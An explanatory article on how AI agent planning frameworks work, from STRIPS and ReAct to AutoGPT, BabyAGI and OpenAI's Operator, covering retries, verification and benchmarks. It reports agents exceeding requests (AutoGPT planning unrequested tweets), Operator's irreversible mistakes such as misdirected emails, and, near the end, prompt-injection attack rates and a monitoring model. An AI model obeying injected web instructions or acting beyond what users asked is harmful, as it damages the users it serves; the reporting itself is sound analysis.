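# Planning frameworks for autonomous AI agents: goal decomposition, retries and how they fail

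## What is a planning framework for an AI agent?

A planning framework is the software around a language model that turns a goal into steps, carries out those steps with tools such as a web browser or a database, and determines what happens when a step fails. The best-known early example is AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023. Other examples are OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. In each, the language model takes in text (and often images) and produces more text, and the surrounding software does everything else.

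### From a text generator to an agent

Suppose someone asks a bare language model to book a room for a party. It can list venues from its training data and draft a polite enquiry, but it cannot check whether those venues still exist or send the enquiry.

Tools fix the second problem and most of the first. A developer describes each tool in the text that the model receives, and the model can then respond with a tool call, which is a structured request for a search, a click or a database write. A program around the model carries out the request, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Each pass through the loop is a step, which consists of the model's decision, the action and the observed result.

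A model retains nothing between calls, so the program keeps a record of past steps and sends it with each call. The full record, called the trajectory, grows with every step and eventually fills the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request, which could exhaust the window. When the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

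The plan can be as simple as a to-do list that the model writes into the record and updates as it works. Codex has a built-in tool for this. Goal decomposition means splitting a goal into smaller tasks, either before acting or along the way.

That leaves the question of when to stop. In Codex the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for developers, also describes a limit on the number of turns, which counts as a failure, and a pause for human approval, after which the run resumes from the same state. Put together, the basic loop is short:

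```
record = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]
repeat at most max_steps times:
    output = model(record)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                  # final answer
    result = run(output.tool_call)     # data, or an error message
    record = record + [output, result]
return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

No line here makes a plan. Any plan is just text in the record, and the model may depart from it. No line checks the answer either, so the run ends when the model reports success, even if the report is wrong. Much of what planning frameworks add fills these gaps. They may add a verifier, which is a test, program, model or person that judges whether a step or result is right. They may also let the agent start subagents, which are further agents that each do part of its task, and save checkpoints, which are states to which a run can return.

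An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and chooses again. Engineers call the software around the model a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists the minimum as memory to carry state between calls and tools to act with. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a longer list, which includes what the model sees, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. A planning framework is a harness, or a product built on one, that manages the steps and what happens when one fails.

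Writers use "agent" in different ways. The formula "agent = model + harness" became popular only in early 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. Bolin uses "agent" to mean the harness itself, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses it to mean the model together with its prompting. A claim that "the agent" improved can therefore refer to different parts of the system.

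### Booking a venue, step by step

An agent might be given a small job, such as finding three venues in Leeds for 40 people on 14 March, comparing prices, booking the cheapest suitable one and emailing the guests. Here is an invented example of how an ordinary run might go.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a plan: find, compare, book, email | The plan enters the record |
| 2 | Search for venues | Ten names; the model picks a hall, a pub room and a gallery |
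| 3 | Open the hall's page | £900, holds 60 |
| 4 | Open the pub's page | Error: the page timed out |
| 5 | Open the pub's page again | £600, holds 30 |
| 6 | Search for a replacement | A boathouse, £750, holds 50 |
| 7 | Open the gallery's page | £1,100, holds 80 |
| 8 | Submit the boathouse's booking form with a £200 deposit | Error: no reply |
| 9 | Look up bookings under the user's name | One booking, confirmed |
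| 10 | Email the guests | Sent |
| 11 | Report to the user, without a tool call | The loop ends |

Decomposition happens at step 1. The right-hand column shows observations, which matter at step 5, where the cheapest venue turns out to be too small. The search at step 6 is replanning, in which the model changes the remaining steps in response to what has happened. Step 5 is also a retry, meaning another attempt at a failed step. This is the simplest kind, which repeats the request unchanged, and it does no harm here because opening a web page twice is safe. A revised retry would change something, such as the search words.

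The error at step 8 is different because the agent can't tell whether the form never arrived or the boathouse took the deposit and only its reply got lost. In the second case, an agent that simply tries again pays twice, so it is safer to check first, as in step 9. Engineers usually guard against this by making the action idempotent, which means that performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Typically the request carries a unique key, and the receiving system ignores a second request with the same key. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protection is weaker with agents. The model writes the request afresh on each attempt, so a key derived from the first version may not match one derived from the second.

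Checkpoints don't help either, because restoring the agent's saved state doesn't undo what it has done in the outside world. Wang and colleagues note that in current frameworks a restored agent can repeat payments it has already made. The user can perhaps cancel the boathouse, but would lose the deposit. Nobody can unsend the emails, and although the agent could send a correction, by then some guests will have made arrangements around the wrong address. So the sensible places for a verifier are just before steps 8 and 10, even if it is only a question to the user.

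Suppose the lookup at step 9 had wrongly returned nothing, and the agent had gone on to book the hall, then the gallery, then venues in the next town. This would be a runaway sequence, a series of actions that continues or spreads beyond what the user wanted because nothing stops it. The step limit in the pseudocode would eventually end it, but only after the agent had paid several deposits.

### Where the idea comes from

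Programs that plan are much older than language models. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver for a robot that had to move around rooms and rearrange objects. Its picture of the world was a set of logical statements. Each thing the robot could do had a matching operator with a name, preconditions that must hold before it applies, and effects, written as a list of statements to add and a list to delete. In this style, the booking might read:

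```
book(venue, date)
  preconditions: free(venue, date), deposit_available
  add:           booked(venue, date)
  delete:        free(venue, date), deposit_available
```

To plan, STRIPS compares the current world model with the goal, looks for an operator that would reduce the difference, and treats that operator's preconditions as a new subproblem. The robot moves only after planning, when it executes the routines that correspond to the operators. STRIPS also treats any statement that an operator does not mention as still true. This works well in a closed room but less well for venues, because another customer can take the boathouse during planning.

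Hierarchical task networks start from tasks instead of a desired end state. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of traveling to New York by plane, car or train. A method states one way to break such a task into smaller ones, and the planner keeps applying methods until only directly executable actions remain. After each replacement, components called critics check for conflicts. In one of the paper's examples, renting a car to reach Las Vegas may use up the money for the show. The basic idea dates from 1974. Erol and colleagues contributed an algorithm they proved sound (every plan it returns is valid) and complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists).

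Planning frameworks for language models grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argued that nothing from outside corrects this reasoning, so a fact invented early on carries through to the end. ReAct therefore alternates reasoning with action. At each step, the agent chooses from $A \cup L$, where $A$ is the set of actions available to it and $L$ is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from $A$ changes or queries the environment and returns an observation. A "thought" from $L$ has no effect on the environment and is only added to the context $c_t$, giving $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought})$, which the model reads when it makes its next choice. The agent can use thoughts to plan, note progress or work out how to handle something unexpected.

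The original results are dated, but they show the effect of alternating thoughts and actions. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, against 45% for the best prompt with actions and no thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4% and plain chain-of-thought 29.4%. Yao and colleagues found a failure there that was peculiar to ReAct, in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They gave it a "finish" action for submitting an answer and stopped it after seven steps because more steps did not help.

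*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation of its own success. It attributes the gains on tasks like ALFWorld to close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, hurt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique for the models of its day, but a much weaker objection to the loop, which no longer depends on such examples. The Codex record that Bolin prints still has a piece of reasoning, then a tool call, then the tool's output.

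### What a language model gains and loses as a planner

STRIPS can't plan an action such as booking a venue until somebody has written down what the action requires and what it changes. For real-world actions, such lists are never complete. A language model already has rough knowledge of these things from its training text, such as that venues have capacities, deposits cost money and invitations go out after the booking. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as in effect replacing the "knowledge engineer" of older AI systems.

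Planning with a language model removes the guarantee, since the model may return an invalid plan or miss one that exists, and either failure can look like success. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans on standard test problems ran without error and reached the goal. They concluded that language models cannot plan by themselves and should propose candidate plans for outside verifiers to check.

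The first half of that conclusion is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new and much harder problems, ranging from stacking blocks to transport. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string, which removes most of the help from common sense.

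The second half is better supported. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for the remaining 115 problems. Corrêa and colleagues identified these failures by running every plan through a validation program, which they could do because each problem came with a complete formal description of its actions. A language model is supposed to make such a description unnecessary. Nobody has one for the Leeds venue market, so an agent working there has to find out whether its plan is valid by acting on it or by asking someone.

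Weaker results also continue to appear. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluates four models on problems of only 2 to 30 actions. The models failed on most of the problems, usually by attempting actions whose preconditions did not hold, and tended not to inspect the state of the world even when they could. Performance seemed to depend mainly on the underlying model, which probably explains much of the gap between this result and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In practice, a validator should block inapplicable actions before they run.

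Some errors would get past such a validator. *SIMMER* (2026) tested cooking plans from six models. Depending on the model, 29% to 52% of plans contained an error that raised no alarm during execution but spoiled the outcome, and 20% to 45% contained at least one irreversible failure. The loop helps most when the environment gives feedback on errors. On a hard set of visual route-planning puzzles in *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% on the first attempt and 59.5% within five attempts with feedback.

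### Long tasks, long contexts and lasting memory

Chen and colleagues argue that "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" describe independent properties, though the terms are often used interchangeably. A long-horizon task is one that needs many steps, whoever attempts it. Context length is a property of the model. A system as a whole has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available in a later one.

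An agent's context window size, its memory between sessions and the length of the tasks it handles are separate properties. An agent with a small context window could book parties in forty cities if the harness summarized each city as the agent finished it, though a summary might drop a detail that mattered later. A larger window does not by itself let a model remember earlier sessions, so a model with an enormous window might still ask in every session which guests are vegetarian. An assistant that has remembered the guests' diets for years may never have done anything longer than a two-step errand.

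Task length is hard to measure in steps, because the number an agent takes depends partly on its mistakes. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number a run takes, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. The venue run above took eleven steps, but would have needed only eight without errors. Researchers therefore often measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

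Longer tasks also leave more room for compounding error, in which errors accumulate or cause further errors, lowering the chance of overall success. If the agent misreads the boathouse's capacity at step 6, it can still make the booking, send the emails and report success, but forty people will turn up at a room that holds fifteen.

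## How does AutoGPT turn a goal into actions?

In 2023, AutoGPT, then called Auto-GPT, was the basic agent loop with one long prompt and about twenty commands. The model chose one command at each step. Toran Bruce Richards put the program on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on March 30 of that year (Fortune, 2023).

An early version of AutoGPT had only 251 lines of Python. Its goals were built in, the first of which was to increase its own "net worth", and its commands were placeholders. For instance, a request for a web search produced only a sentence announcing the search. Later versions had working commands and prompted the user for a name, a role and up to five goals.

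### One reply, one command

The harness combined the user's entries with fixed text about constraints, available commands and the required form of reply. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the whole prompt and several of GPT-4's replies. The prompt's wording matches *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a partial copy from April 19. The commands covered web searches, files, Python programs, subagents and tweets. Another command did nothing, and one declared the task complete and shut the program down.

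Every reply had to be in JSON, a text format with labeled fields that a program can read. In the forum post, the agent's name is Story-GPT and its only goal is to write a short story about flowers. This is its first reply, shortened and reworded:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text":      "The task is a story about flowers.",
    "reasoning": "The user probably wants something original.",
    "plan":      "- look up what flowers symbolize
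                  - list ideas, pick one, outline it
                  - draft, save to a file, edit
                  - make a cover image
                  - tweet the story and image to the user",
    "criticism": "Avoid plagiarism and cliches.",
    "speak":     "I'll research, write and edit a story."
  },
  "command": {"name": "google",
              "args": {"input": "flower symbolism"}}
}
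```

The harness acted only on the last field. It ran the search, stored the reply and the result, and prompted the model for its next command.

The harness printed the "plan" on the user's screen but never used it to choose an action or to check that a command matched it. In the second reply, the model rewrote the list without the finished research item and left the other lines unchanged. It could equally have dropped an unfinished item. The plan could also grow beyond the goal. Here it includes a cover image and a tweet that nobody had asked for.

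The same model wrote the "criticism" field in the same reply, using the same information. The field could remind the model to avoid clichés, but it couldn't reveal that a search result was wrong, because the model had nothing new to compare the result with. After running the prompt by hand for a night, the forum poster doubted that the field was necessary. "Reasoning" seemed more useful, and removing it caused problems.

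That difference makes sense because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so reasoning written before the command can influence it. *Decoding Auto-GPT* traces this reasoning-first format to ReAct. In the 251-line version, the command came first, so the model had already chosen its action before it wrote any reasons.

When a command failed, the harness added the error message to the record and prompted the model for the next command as usual. After a failed search, for example, the model chose whether to repeat it, reword it or give up. The harness retried by itself in only two situations. If OpenAI's service refused a request because of too much traffic, the harness waited ten seconds and sent it again. If a reply wasn't valid JSON, the harness tried simple repairs, such as removing tab characters, and then used a model to fix the text.

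### Memory, approval and continuous mode

The prompt told the model that its short-term memory was limited to 4,000 words and that it should save important information to files. For each call, the harness started with the fixed prompt, which included the goals, and then added as many recent messages as would fit, working backward from the newest. Every call therefore included the goals, but early results dropped out as newer messages filled the space.

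A second store held older material. After each step, the harness saved the model's reply, the result and any user comment. Before the next step, it searched this store for up to ten entries resembling the last nine messages and put them in the prompt as events from the agent's past. The store could use Pinecone, a database that finds texts with similar meanings. But similar entries aren't always useful. If an agent has just failed to read the same web page three times, the entries most like its recent messages are likely to be about that page.

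By default, the harness displayed each command and waited for the user's approval before running it. The user could type "y" to allow it, "y -20" to allow twenty in a row, "n" to quit, or a comment. A comment canceled the command and was sent to the model in place of a result. Comments were the user's only way to steer the agent, because the prompt ruled out "user assistance" and there was no command for asking a question.

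Continuous mode removed the approval step. AutoGPT's developers advise against it in their user guide and warn that it "may cause your AI to run forever" or do things the user would not normally authorize. The `--continuous-limit` option sets a maximum number of steps. Without it, the run continues until the model marks the task complete or the user interrupts it. In the Leeds booking, a user who approved each command could have stopped a second deposit. Typing "y -20" at the start would have authorized the search, the deposit and the emails at once.

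### BabyAGI's task queue

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, described a similar agent on March 28, 2023, two days before Auto-GPT appeared. He then cut it down to 105 lines of code and called it BabyAGI. Its plan is a real data structure, a queue of tasks that the program stores and works through. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* contains a version built with LangChain, an open-source toolkit for linking prompts together. It has separate prompts for doing, creating and ranking tasks:

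```
queue = ["Make a todo list"]
repeat until max_iterations:
    task   = remove first task from queue
    result = model(DO, objective, names of past tasks, task)
    store(task, result)
    new    = model(CREATE, objective, task, result, queue)
    queue  = model(RANK, objective, queue + new)
```

With a queue, the program always has a list of what remains, and the task at the front comes next whatever the model has just been writing about. However, the list can easily grow faster than the agent works through it. If $q_t$ is the number of waiting tasks before step $t$ and $n_t$ is the number that the step adds, then

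$$q_{t+1} = q_t - 1 + n_t,$$

so the queue grows whenever a finished task produces more than one new task on average.

In LangChain's sample run, the agent's objective is to write a weather report for San Francisco. Each of the first two steps removed one task from the queue and added five, so the queue grew from one task to five to nine. At that rate it would hold 41 tasks after ten steps. The second step also moved the report-writing task from third to eighth, behind new tasks such as researching historical weather patterns. The run stopped after three steps, the limit set in the guide, and the agent never wrote the report.

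The prompts make this hard to avoid. None of them includes a check for whether the agent has met the objective, and the ranking prompt includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks." The creation prompt lists the unfinished tasks but only the latest finished one, so the model can easily propose work it has already done.

This version also had no tools, so it couldn't look up the weather. It still reported a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, then gave 60 to 70 in the next step. The prompt for doing a task contained the names of earlier tasks but not their results, so the model couldn't see its earlier forecast. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to the JavaScript version, acknowledges that without tools the agent produces a list of tasks but no concrete results.

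Nakajima later changed the design so that the agent creates its tasks once at the start and records which tasks depend on which, according to E2B, a company that catalogs agents. This stops the queue from growing but presumably makes the agent less able to respond to surprises.

### What users found

*Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023) records several runs from April 2023. An agent assigned to choose investments found a Forbes article and repeatedly tried to download it, even after Corin told it to look for mutual funds instead. On a second attempt, it chose the "do nothing" command. When asked for stocks worth buying, it chose "do nothing" again, with the same plan and criticism. The criticism was to make informed decisions, which did not help the agent get started.

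A dinner-party agent got stuck in a different way. The user had asked only for three appetizers, but the agent searched a recipe article for appetizers that were easy and could be made in advance. The article didn't have that information, so the agent got nothing from it. When given the simpler goal of finding one healthy recipe, the agent visited the same site several times before recommending a soup, and its link to the recipe didn't work.

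Long unattended runs could accomplish nothing. One user of a hosted version, insightful_clock, approved twenty steps of research and came back to find twenty failed searches (*google search failed repeatedly*).

Failed steps cost as much as successful ones. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. TechTarget gave GPT-4's price at the time as $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens. At that price, a 3,000-token prompt would cost 9 cents, and fifty steps with prompts that size would cost $4.50, not counting the replies. Fortune warned that programs running in continuous loops could quickly run up large bills. AutoGPT's prompt included a reminder that every command has a cost, but the loop did not track spending.

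*AutoGen* (2023) reported that Auto-GPT struggled with tasks that had complex rules and was hard to instruct properly for MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks. This report deserves some caution because the paper introduced a competing framework. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested agents of this type with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Vicuna on simulated shopping and household tasks. They found that performance improved significantly when the agent also received suggestions from a model trained on examples of the task.

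### Was the model or the design at fault?

The invalid JSON, the broken recipe link and most of the repetition look like failures of the models. The model repeated commands even though the record it was given already showed that they had failed. Yao and colleagues had seen the same behavior with ReAct and a different model, so it wasn't unique to Auto-GPT. Codex now runs much the same loop for hundreds of tool calls. Some of the failures may also have come from using a weaker model than users realized. The project was advertised as a GPT-4 experiment, but the main loop in one early version used the "fast" model setting, which a code comment identifies as GPT-3.5.

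Other faults came from the design, and a better model would not have removed them. The command for reading a web page took a question and returned an answer to it, so the main model could miss useful material that didn't fit the question, as happened with the dinner-party agent. According to the forum post, each reply went into the next prompt twice, which wasted scarce space. New subagents received earlier results only if the main model copied them into the instructions. Most of these subagents only made decisions that the main model could have made, and removing them cut the number of model calls roughly in half.

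The twenty failed searches involved both. The search tool had evidently stopped working, and the model kept calling it, but a few lines of ordinary code could have stopped the run after three identical failures. BabyAGI's growing queue is mostly a design fault, because the program prompted the model for new tasks after every step and gave it no way to finish early. A stronger model might add fewer tasks, but it still couldn't mark the objective as met.

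Some failures probably came from ordinary bugs. On the GitHub page for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the developers called the program experimental and warned that the newest code might often be broken.

### What AutoGPT is now

A company formed around the project in 2023 and raised a reported $12 million, according to AI Engineer, a directory of AI organizations. Its main product is now a platform for building workflows, and the original program is still available as AutoGPT Classic. The first BabyAGI is in an archive, and the name now refers to an experimental framework for an agent that builds itself.

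The AutoGPT platform's documentation defines an agent as "essentially an automated workflow". According to AutoGPT's *Agent Builder Guide*, the user builds one by placing blocks on a canvas and connecting them. Each block performs one action, such as generating text with a language model or calling an outside service, and passes its output to the next block. The plan is therefore a saved diagram that the platform follows. A language model may write the text inside a block, but it no longer has to choose the next step, as it did in the original program.

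A block that fails sends data to a separate error output. The person who built the workflow decides whether to show the error to the user or pass it to fallback blocks. For the Leeds booking, an error from the booking form could lead to a block that looks up existing reservations before anything else happens. This is much more predictable than asking a model what to do, but it only covers failures that the builder anticipated.

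In late 2026, AutoGPT's homepage leads with 33 AI "Experts" for jobs such as sales and research, and an assistant called Otto that passes work to them. Users describe what they want in ordinary English, as they did in 2023. They can still set out the steps themselves in the visual builder, which is no longer the first thing new visitors see. They also choose which accounts each Expert can access and how much it may spend before it needs approval; the page's example is $20.

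## How does OpenAI's Operator plan and correct itself?

Operator was an agent that used a web browser by looking at the page and working a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI released it on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI trained Operator's model to plan and to recover from errors, whereas AutoGPT's prompt required the model to write a plan in every reply. Operator's response to a failed click therefore depended mostly on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which a user can't edit like a prompt.

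### From screenshot to click

Operator's model, the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), was built on GPT-4o, which could read images as well as text. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes its loop. The harness adds a screenshot of the browser to the model's context. The model reasons in writing about what to do next, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then outputs a click, a scroll or some typing. The harness performs that action with a virtual mouse and keyboard, then adds a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model decides that it has finished or that it needs the user.

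As in ReAct, the model planned in its written reasoning and then acted, but it observed the screen as pixels. AutoGPT needed separate code for each of its twenty or so commands, while Operator's few actions worked on almost any website, including sites that offer no interface for programs. But a booking that a program could make with one request might take Operator a dozen clicks, and each click could go wrong.

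### Training in place of a template

OpenAI trained CUA using supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the model learned to imitate examples, including demonstrations by people solving tasks on a computer, which taught it to read a screen and click accurately. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to good results. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's safety testing, reinforcement learning gave the model "reasoning, error correction, and the ability to adapt to unexpected events".

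A plausible reason for leaving error correction to the second stage is that people who demonstrate a task usually do it properly, so their recordings contain few mistakes to recover from. A model that practices makes many mistakes and succeeds only if it recovers from them.

But a trained habit works best in situations that resemble the training. When CUA used an interface that it had rarely used in training, OpenAI observed a lot of trial and error and inefficient actions. CUA completed a formatting task in an online HTML editor in only 4 of 10 attempts, while it created a shopping list in Todoist, a to-do app, in all 10 attempts.

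The wording of the request still mattered. One of OpenAI's test tasks was to find a London concert hall on a venue-hire site, with parking, wheelchair access and a price limit. CUA succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. When the prompt gave the hours in full and suggested looking in the filters section, it succeeded in 8 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the system card reports a larger effect on another task. Operator never managed to load a certain software package and launch a server from it until the testers wrote more detailed prompts to work around its weaknesses. Then it succeeded 90% of the time. The model could already carry out the steps but lacked a good approach to the task, so training had moved much of the planning into the model, but not all of it.

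### Recovering from a rejected date

Suppose Operator is booking the Leeds venue for 14 March, and the form requires dates with the day first, then the month. This invented run shows how the loop would handle that format.

| What the screenshot shows | The model's reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| An empty date field, already selected | Enter the date | Type "03/14" |
| A red message asking for a valid date | The format may be wrong, so use the calendar | Click the calendar icon |
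| A calendar open at February | The party is in March | Click the arrow for the next month |
| March, with the 14th available | This is the right day | Click "14" |
| "14 March" in the field and no message | The date is set | Click "Continue" |

This is a revised retry. The model only has to detect the red message, so the harness needs no code to classify the second step as a failure. Web designers put such messages where people will see them. An emptied field, a grayed-out button or a calendar on the wrong month would be just as visible.

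Suppose the party is on 4 March. The agent types "03/04" and the form accepts it as 3 April. No error message appears, and the next screenshot shows exactly what the agent typed. The agent can catch the error only if a later page spells out the month and the model compares that date with the goal.

Some facts never appear on the screen, such as whether the boathouse received the deposit before its page froze. A screenshot also omits whatever is further down the page, and it can be out of date a second later. Newer agents still have this weakness. Snorkel AI, a partner in a 2026 test of computer use called OSWorld 2.0, reports that when a task depends on hidden or changing information, agents lose track and repeat earlier work, miss updates or act on outdated plans.

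Operator could also misread what was on the screen. In one of the system card's tests, it had to report the first 60 letters of a virus's genetic sequence. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters every time. When it needed a long password or a Bitcoin address, it almost always read the characters off the screen and retyped them instead of copying and pasting. Operator succeeded in creating a Bitcoin wallet 10% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on, so its failures probably came from having to use a screen and mouse.

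Retrying doesn't help much with this kind of error, because the model checks its work with the same faulty reading that caused the mistake. OpenAI found that errors in editing on-screen text often made the whole task fail, or compounded until the agent used up its remaining time trying to fix them. Some agents instead receive an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons and text on the screen, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld* gives as a typical input. The tree would avoid the misread letters, but it wouldn't help with a date that the form processes incorrectly.

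### Scores at launch and since

OpenAI published results on three tests in January 2025. The "earlier best" column gives the best previous result for an agent that worked through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

| Test | What the agent does | CUA | Earlier best | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Tasks across a whole computer, including files, settings and several programs | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
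| WebArena | Tasks on offline imitations of shops, forums and content-management sites | 58.1% | 36.2% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | Mostly simple tasks on live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps | 87.0% | 56.0% | not given |

Specialized web-browsing agents had already reached 57.1% on WebArena and 87.0% on WebVoyager. CUA matched these scores with a general method that also worked outside the browser.

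OSWorld has 369 tasks and checks the state of the computer at the end of each one, so an agent gets no credit for claiming success on a task it hasn't completed. CUA's score rose when OpenAI allowed it more steps. It may have used the extra steps to correct itself, although some tasks may simply have needed more steps.

The sample OSWorld prompt that OpenAI published includes advice to copy and paste if typos are a concern. It also includes the sentence "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." The benchmark score therefore comes from an agent that acts without asking, which is not how people were supposed to use Operator.

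OpenAI's models have since passed the human score. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released an updated version called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. GPT-5.4, which came out on March 5, 2026, scored 75% on it, according to the blog Future Humanism (2026). The blog compares this with 72.4% for people, the figure OpenAI had already quoted for the original test.

OSWorld 2.0 is much harder than the original OSWorld. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The original graded each task pass or fail, but the new test also has a partial score, the average share of checkpoints an agent passes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, got a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol,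 an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes per task.

The 72.6% score isn't comparable with Operator's 38.1%. The tasks are far longer now, which makes the new score more impressive, but an agent could pass three quarters of the checkpoints on every task and complete none of them. In the Leeds example, it might find the right venue, book the right day and pay the deposit, but then email last year's guests. Snorkel AI reports that on the longest tasks, the best agents almost never finished everything, however many steps they had, though that result probably predates Astra.

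OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists benchmarks from the launch charts, but OSWorld isn't among them, so the September score is the most recent one to use.

### Testing for mistakes

Benchmarks count tasks that an agent fails to complete. They say little about the damage it does along the way, which OpenAI measured separately. Before adding any safeguards, it ran Operator's model on 100 prompts that resembled likely uses, such as shopping and managing email. The system card reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

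- The agent sent an email to the wrong person.
- It wrongly removed email labels in bulk, on two occasions.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

None of these mistakes would normally produce an error message. An email to the wrong Sam is delivered just like one to the right Sam, so the loop's ability to recover from visible errors doesn't help. With only 100 tasks in the sample, five serious mistakes are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

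OpenAI's main remedy was to train the model to ask for confirmation before an action with outside effects, such as sending an email or placing an order. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. This measure, called recall, doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

The model couldn't skip AutoGPT's approval step, but the user had to approve even harmless searches. Operator let the model decide when to request confirmation. The Leeds booking calls for confirmation twice, for the deposit and for the emails. If Operator requests confirmation 92% of the time when it is needed, and the misses are independent, the chance that it does so both times is $0.92^2$, or about 85%.

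OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that held in ordinary use, a rate of five serious mistakes per 100 tasks would fall to about one per 200. The estimate is very close to the recall figure, so OpenAI may have assumed that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. That seems optimistic, because the model that made the mistake also writes the question. Someone who reads "Shall I set the reminder?" may well say yes without checking the date.

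An attacker can also write a web page to cause a wrong action. In a prompt injection, text on the page contains instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. OpenAI collected 31 such attacks that had worked on older versions of the model. The model was susceptible to 62% of them with no protection, 47% with protective instructions in its prompt, and 23% in its final version. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitoring model caught it.

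### Handing control back to the user

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how Operator could stop and give the browser to the user when it got stuck. OpenAI also trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Users could take control at any time.

Operator took no screenshots of private information while the user was typing it. This protected passwords but left a gap in the agent's record. If the user changed the date while entering the card number, the agent would have to detect the change from the next screenshot.

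On sensitive sites such as email, Operator's "watch mode" paused the run whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The pause didn't depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI also trained the model to decline banking transactions and some high-stakes decisions, which it did in 94% of test cases.

### What became of Operator

Within months, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, which it had trained more heavily for reasoning. OpenAI gave the o3 version extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Developers who used CUA in their own software stayed on the older version. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI announced that Operator was now part of ChatGPT, under the name ChatGPT agent, and that the separate website would close in the following weeks.

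Computer use has since become a standard ability of OpenAI's general models. As of late 2026, it is available in ChatGPT Work (for professional tasks), in the coding agent Codex, and to developers. Astra also handles questions more flexibly than Operator did. In Codex, it can ask the user a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes a sensible assumption when the stakes are low and waits when they are high. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's correction for a new goal and lost track of the original request.

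More of the safety now also comes from training. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%, where lower is better, and Astra scored 2.4%. Adding Auto-review, a separate check that can block an action, brought Sol down to 4.3% and Astra to 1.8%. On this test, the older model, Sol, clearly needed the separate check, but Astra gained little from it.

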